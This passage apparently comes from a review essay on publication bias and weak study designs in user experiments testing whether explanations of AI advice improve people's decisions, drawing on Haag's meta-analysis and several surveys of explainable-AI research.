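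Haag departed from the checklist in one respect, by rating experiments as low risk if their only problem was the lack of a study protocol (a plan written in advance), because preregistration is uncommon in many fields and in conference papers. That reason is fair, and a strict rating might have left very few low-risk experiments. But a protocol is the main safeguard against choosing analyses after seeing the data. Some of the experiments behind the estimate of 0.05 may therefore have had no protection against this, so the estimate could still be too high.

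### Whether null results go missing

Designers and lawmakers widely assume that explanations help, so a finding that they don't is newsworthy. Carton and colleagues put such a finding in their paper's title. Kolter (2020) and co-authors ran a large experiment with placebic explanations as a control, and reported in their abstract that feature attributions were of marginal use and in some cases led to worse decisions.

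Papers that compare explained with unexplained advice often make other comparisons too. A team that finds no benefit from explanations may still find a large benefit from the advice itself or, like Marusich and colleagues, a change in reliance. Those findings can get the paper accepted, and the null result is then published with them. Most of the experiments that Haag pooled had null results, so journals and conferences evidently don't routinely reject them.

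The pressure against null results may be strongest for people who invent explanation techniques. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that publishing culture in computer science discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, "especially those which fail", because they present nothing new. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas describes a survey of explainability papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, which found that most proposed new methods and very few dealt with evaluation.

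A team whose new technique doesn't help people can leave out the user study and report an automated measure of quality instead. If that happens often, the published null results will mostly concern established techniques, and the inventors' own failures will be missing. This is a guess, because nobody can count unreported studies.

**Choosing among outcomes.** Researchers can also publish an experiment and leave out, or play down, the part that failed. Many of these experiments measure accuracy, speed, trust, satisfaction and understanding. If explanations affected none of the five, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be:

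1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A study that measures several outcomes is more likely to find a significant result by chance, and testing several kinds of explanation raises that likelihood further. Researchers can then build the paper around the outcome that reached significance. This will mislead readers who rely on titles and abstracts, as well as reviewers who count papers as positive or negative.

A meta-analysis of accuracy avoids this problem only if the papers report accuracy in full. Haag excluded 101 reports because they gave no quantitative measure of how well people performed the task. Many of those researchers probably never measured it, but some may have left out their results. Null results could also be over-represented among the 8 reports that Haag excluded for missing standard deviations, because researchers may be less careful to report a difference fully when they consider it uninteresting.

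Even so, the 8 reports can't have made much difference to the average. The 27 included reports supplied 68 comparisons, or about 2.5 each, so the 8 might have added about 20. If all 20 had shown an effect of exactly zero, the pooled effect would have been:

(68 × 0.09) / (68 + 20) = 0.07

By a similar calculation, about 30 unpublished comparisons of average size, all with zero effect, would be enough to make Haag's result non-significant. They would lower the pooled estimate, which is already small, only to about 0.06.

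Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) expected any publication bias to favour experiments in which people and AI did better together than either did alone. They found the opposite on average, so they consider bias unlikely to account for their result. Similarly, if failures are missing from the record on explanations, then explanations help even less than the pooled figure of 0.09 suggests. For the average benefit to be much larger, researchers would have to publish failures far more readily than successes, which seems unlikely in a field that mostly proposes new techniques.

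### Experiments that could not have found a null result

Some selection happens before anyone collects data. If every participant in an experiment sees an explanation, the researchers can't find that explanations make no difference, because there is no comparison group. Haag discarded 82 reports for lack of a suitable comparison group and analysed 27. A funnel plot would not reveal this gap, because such experiments can be of any size, so their results are missing from all parts of the plot.

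Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. They report that most of the studies fell short on reproducibility, comparison with a baseline, placebic explanations or discussion of their own limitations. They also found that the participants and tasks usually bore little resemblance to the people and settings the explanations were for. They want the AI community to give more credit to good user studies and to rely less on measures that involve no people.

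A comparison group doesn't help much if the comparison is too easy. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found studies that only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable. Other studies asked people to choose between the explanation being tested and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. A positive result in such a study is nearly worthless as evidence, because a null result would be surprising.

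Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations on people, although the exact share is uncertain. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

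The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but the list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants" would have counted as having no human test. Peters and Carman had found 220 papers with user studies by July 2022, and Pičulin and colleagues found 607, nearly five times as many as this search. That would be about 3% of the 18,254 papers, though the two searches covered different sets of papers.

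Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their own search had missed nine-tenths of the human studies, the share of papers with such studies would be only 7%.

Some of the untested papers did not need evidence about decisions, because the researchers were building explanations to help engineers find faults in a model or applying an existing technique to a scientific dataset. But when a paper presents a technique as making AI understandable to people without testing it, the paper cannot produce a null result that would contradict the claim. Haag's 27 reports are therefore a small and unusual part of the literature, written by researchers who were willing to measure how well people did with and without explanations. The pooled effect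 may not apply to techniques whose inventors never ran that comparison.

### Preregistration and better tests

When researchers preregister an experiment, anyone can check whether they reported the outcome they planned to measure and whether the experiment ever led to a paper. Several of the more informative experiments on explanations were preregistered, including those by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on apartment prices and by Wang and colleagues on hiring.

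Preregistration seems to be unusual in this field. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers while looking for ideas to use in financial services. Collins found almost no preregistration, and fewer than 10% of the papers had data in a public repository. About 20% of the authors Collins emailed sent their materials within a day, typically people in economics and business schools, but most never replied. The main conferences encourage data sharing but don't require it. This is one practitioner's account and not a systematic count, but it fits Haag's description of preregistration as uncommon.

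Collins doesn't expect a wave of failed replications like the one in psychology, because repeating these experiments often means rebuilding a custom AI model and interface. Errors in the record may therefore last longer than in a field where experiments are easier to repeat.

Comparing preregistered experiments with the rest would be a direct check for publication bias. If selective reporting inflates the benefit of explanations, effects should be smaller in the preregistered experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) recorded whether each experiment was preregistered but did not publish this comparison. A difference would not be conclusive, since teams that preregister may also run larger and more careful experiments.

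None of the meta-analyses in the table above reports either of two more specialised checks. The first, a p-curve, shows how the significant p-values in a literature are distributed. If there is no true effect and no selective analysis, they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A true effect produces more very small p-values, and researchers who adjust their analysis until it reaches significance tend to produce a cluster just below 0.05.

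A p-curve would be of little use for an effect this small. If every experiment had 57 people per group and explanations had a true effect of 0.09, about 55% of the significant p-values would be below 0.025, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Telling the two cases apart reliably would take nearly 800 significant results, far more than the total number of comparisons Haag found.

A selection model is more promising. The analyst estimates the average effect together with how much more likely significant results are to be published, and then corrects the average. The model can also allow true effects to vary between settings. With 68 comparisons, most of them not significant, the corrected estimate would still be imprecise.

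Registered reports would address publication bias directly. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan for the experiment and agrees to publish the results, whether null or positive. Reviewers could also insist on a large enough sample and a group that receives the AI's advice without an explanation, while the researchers can still change the design.
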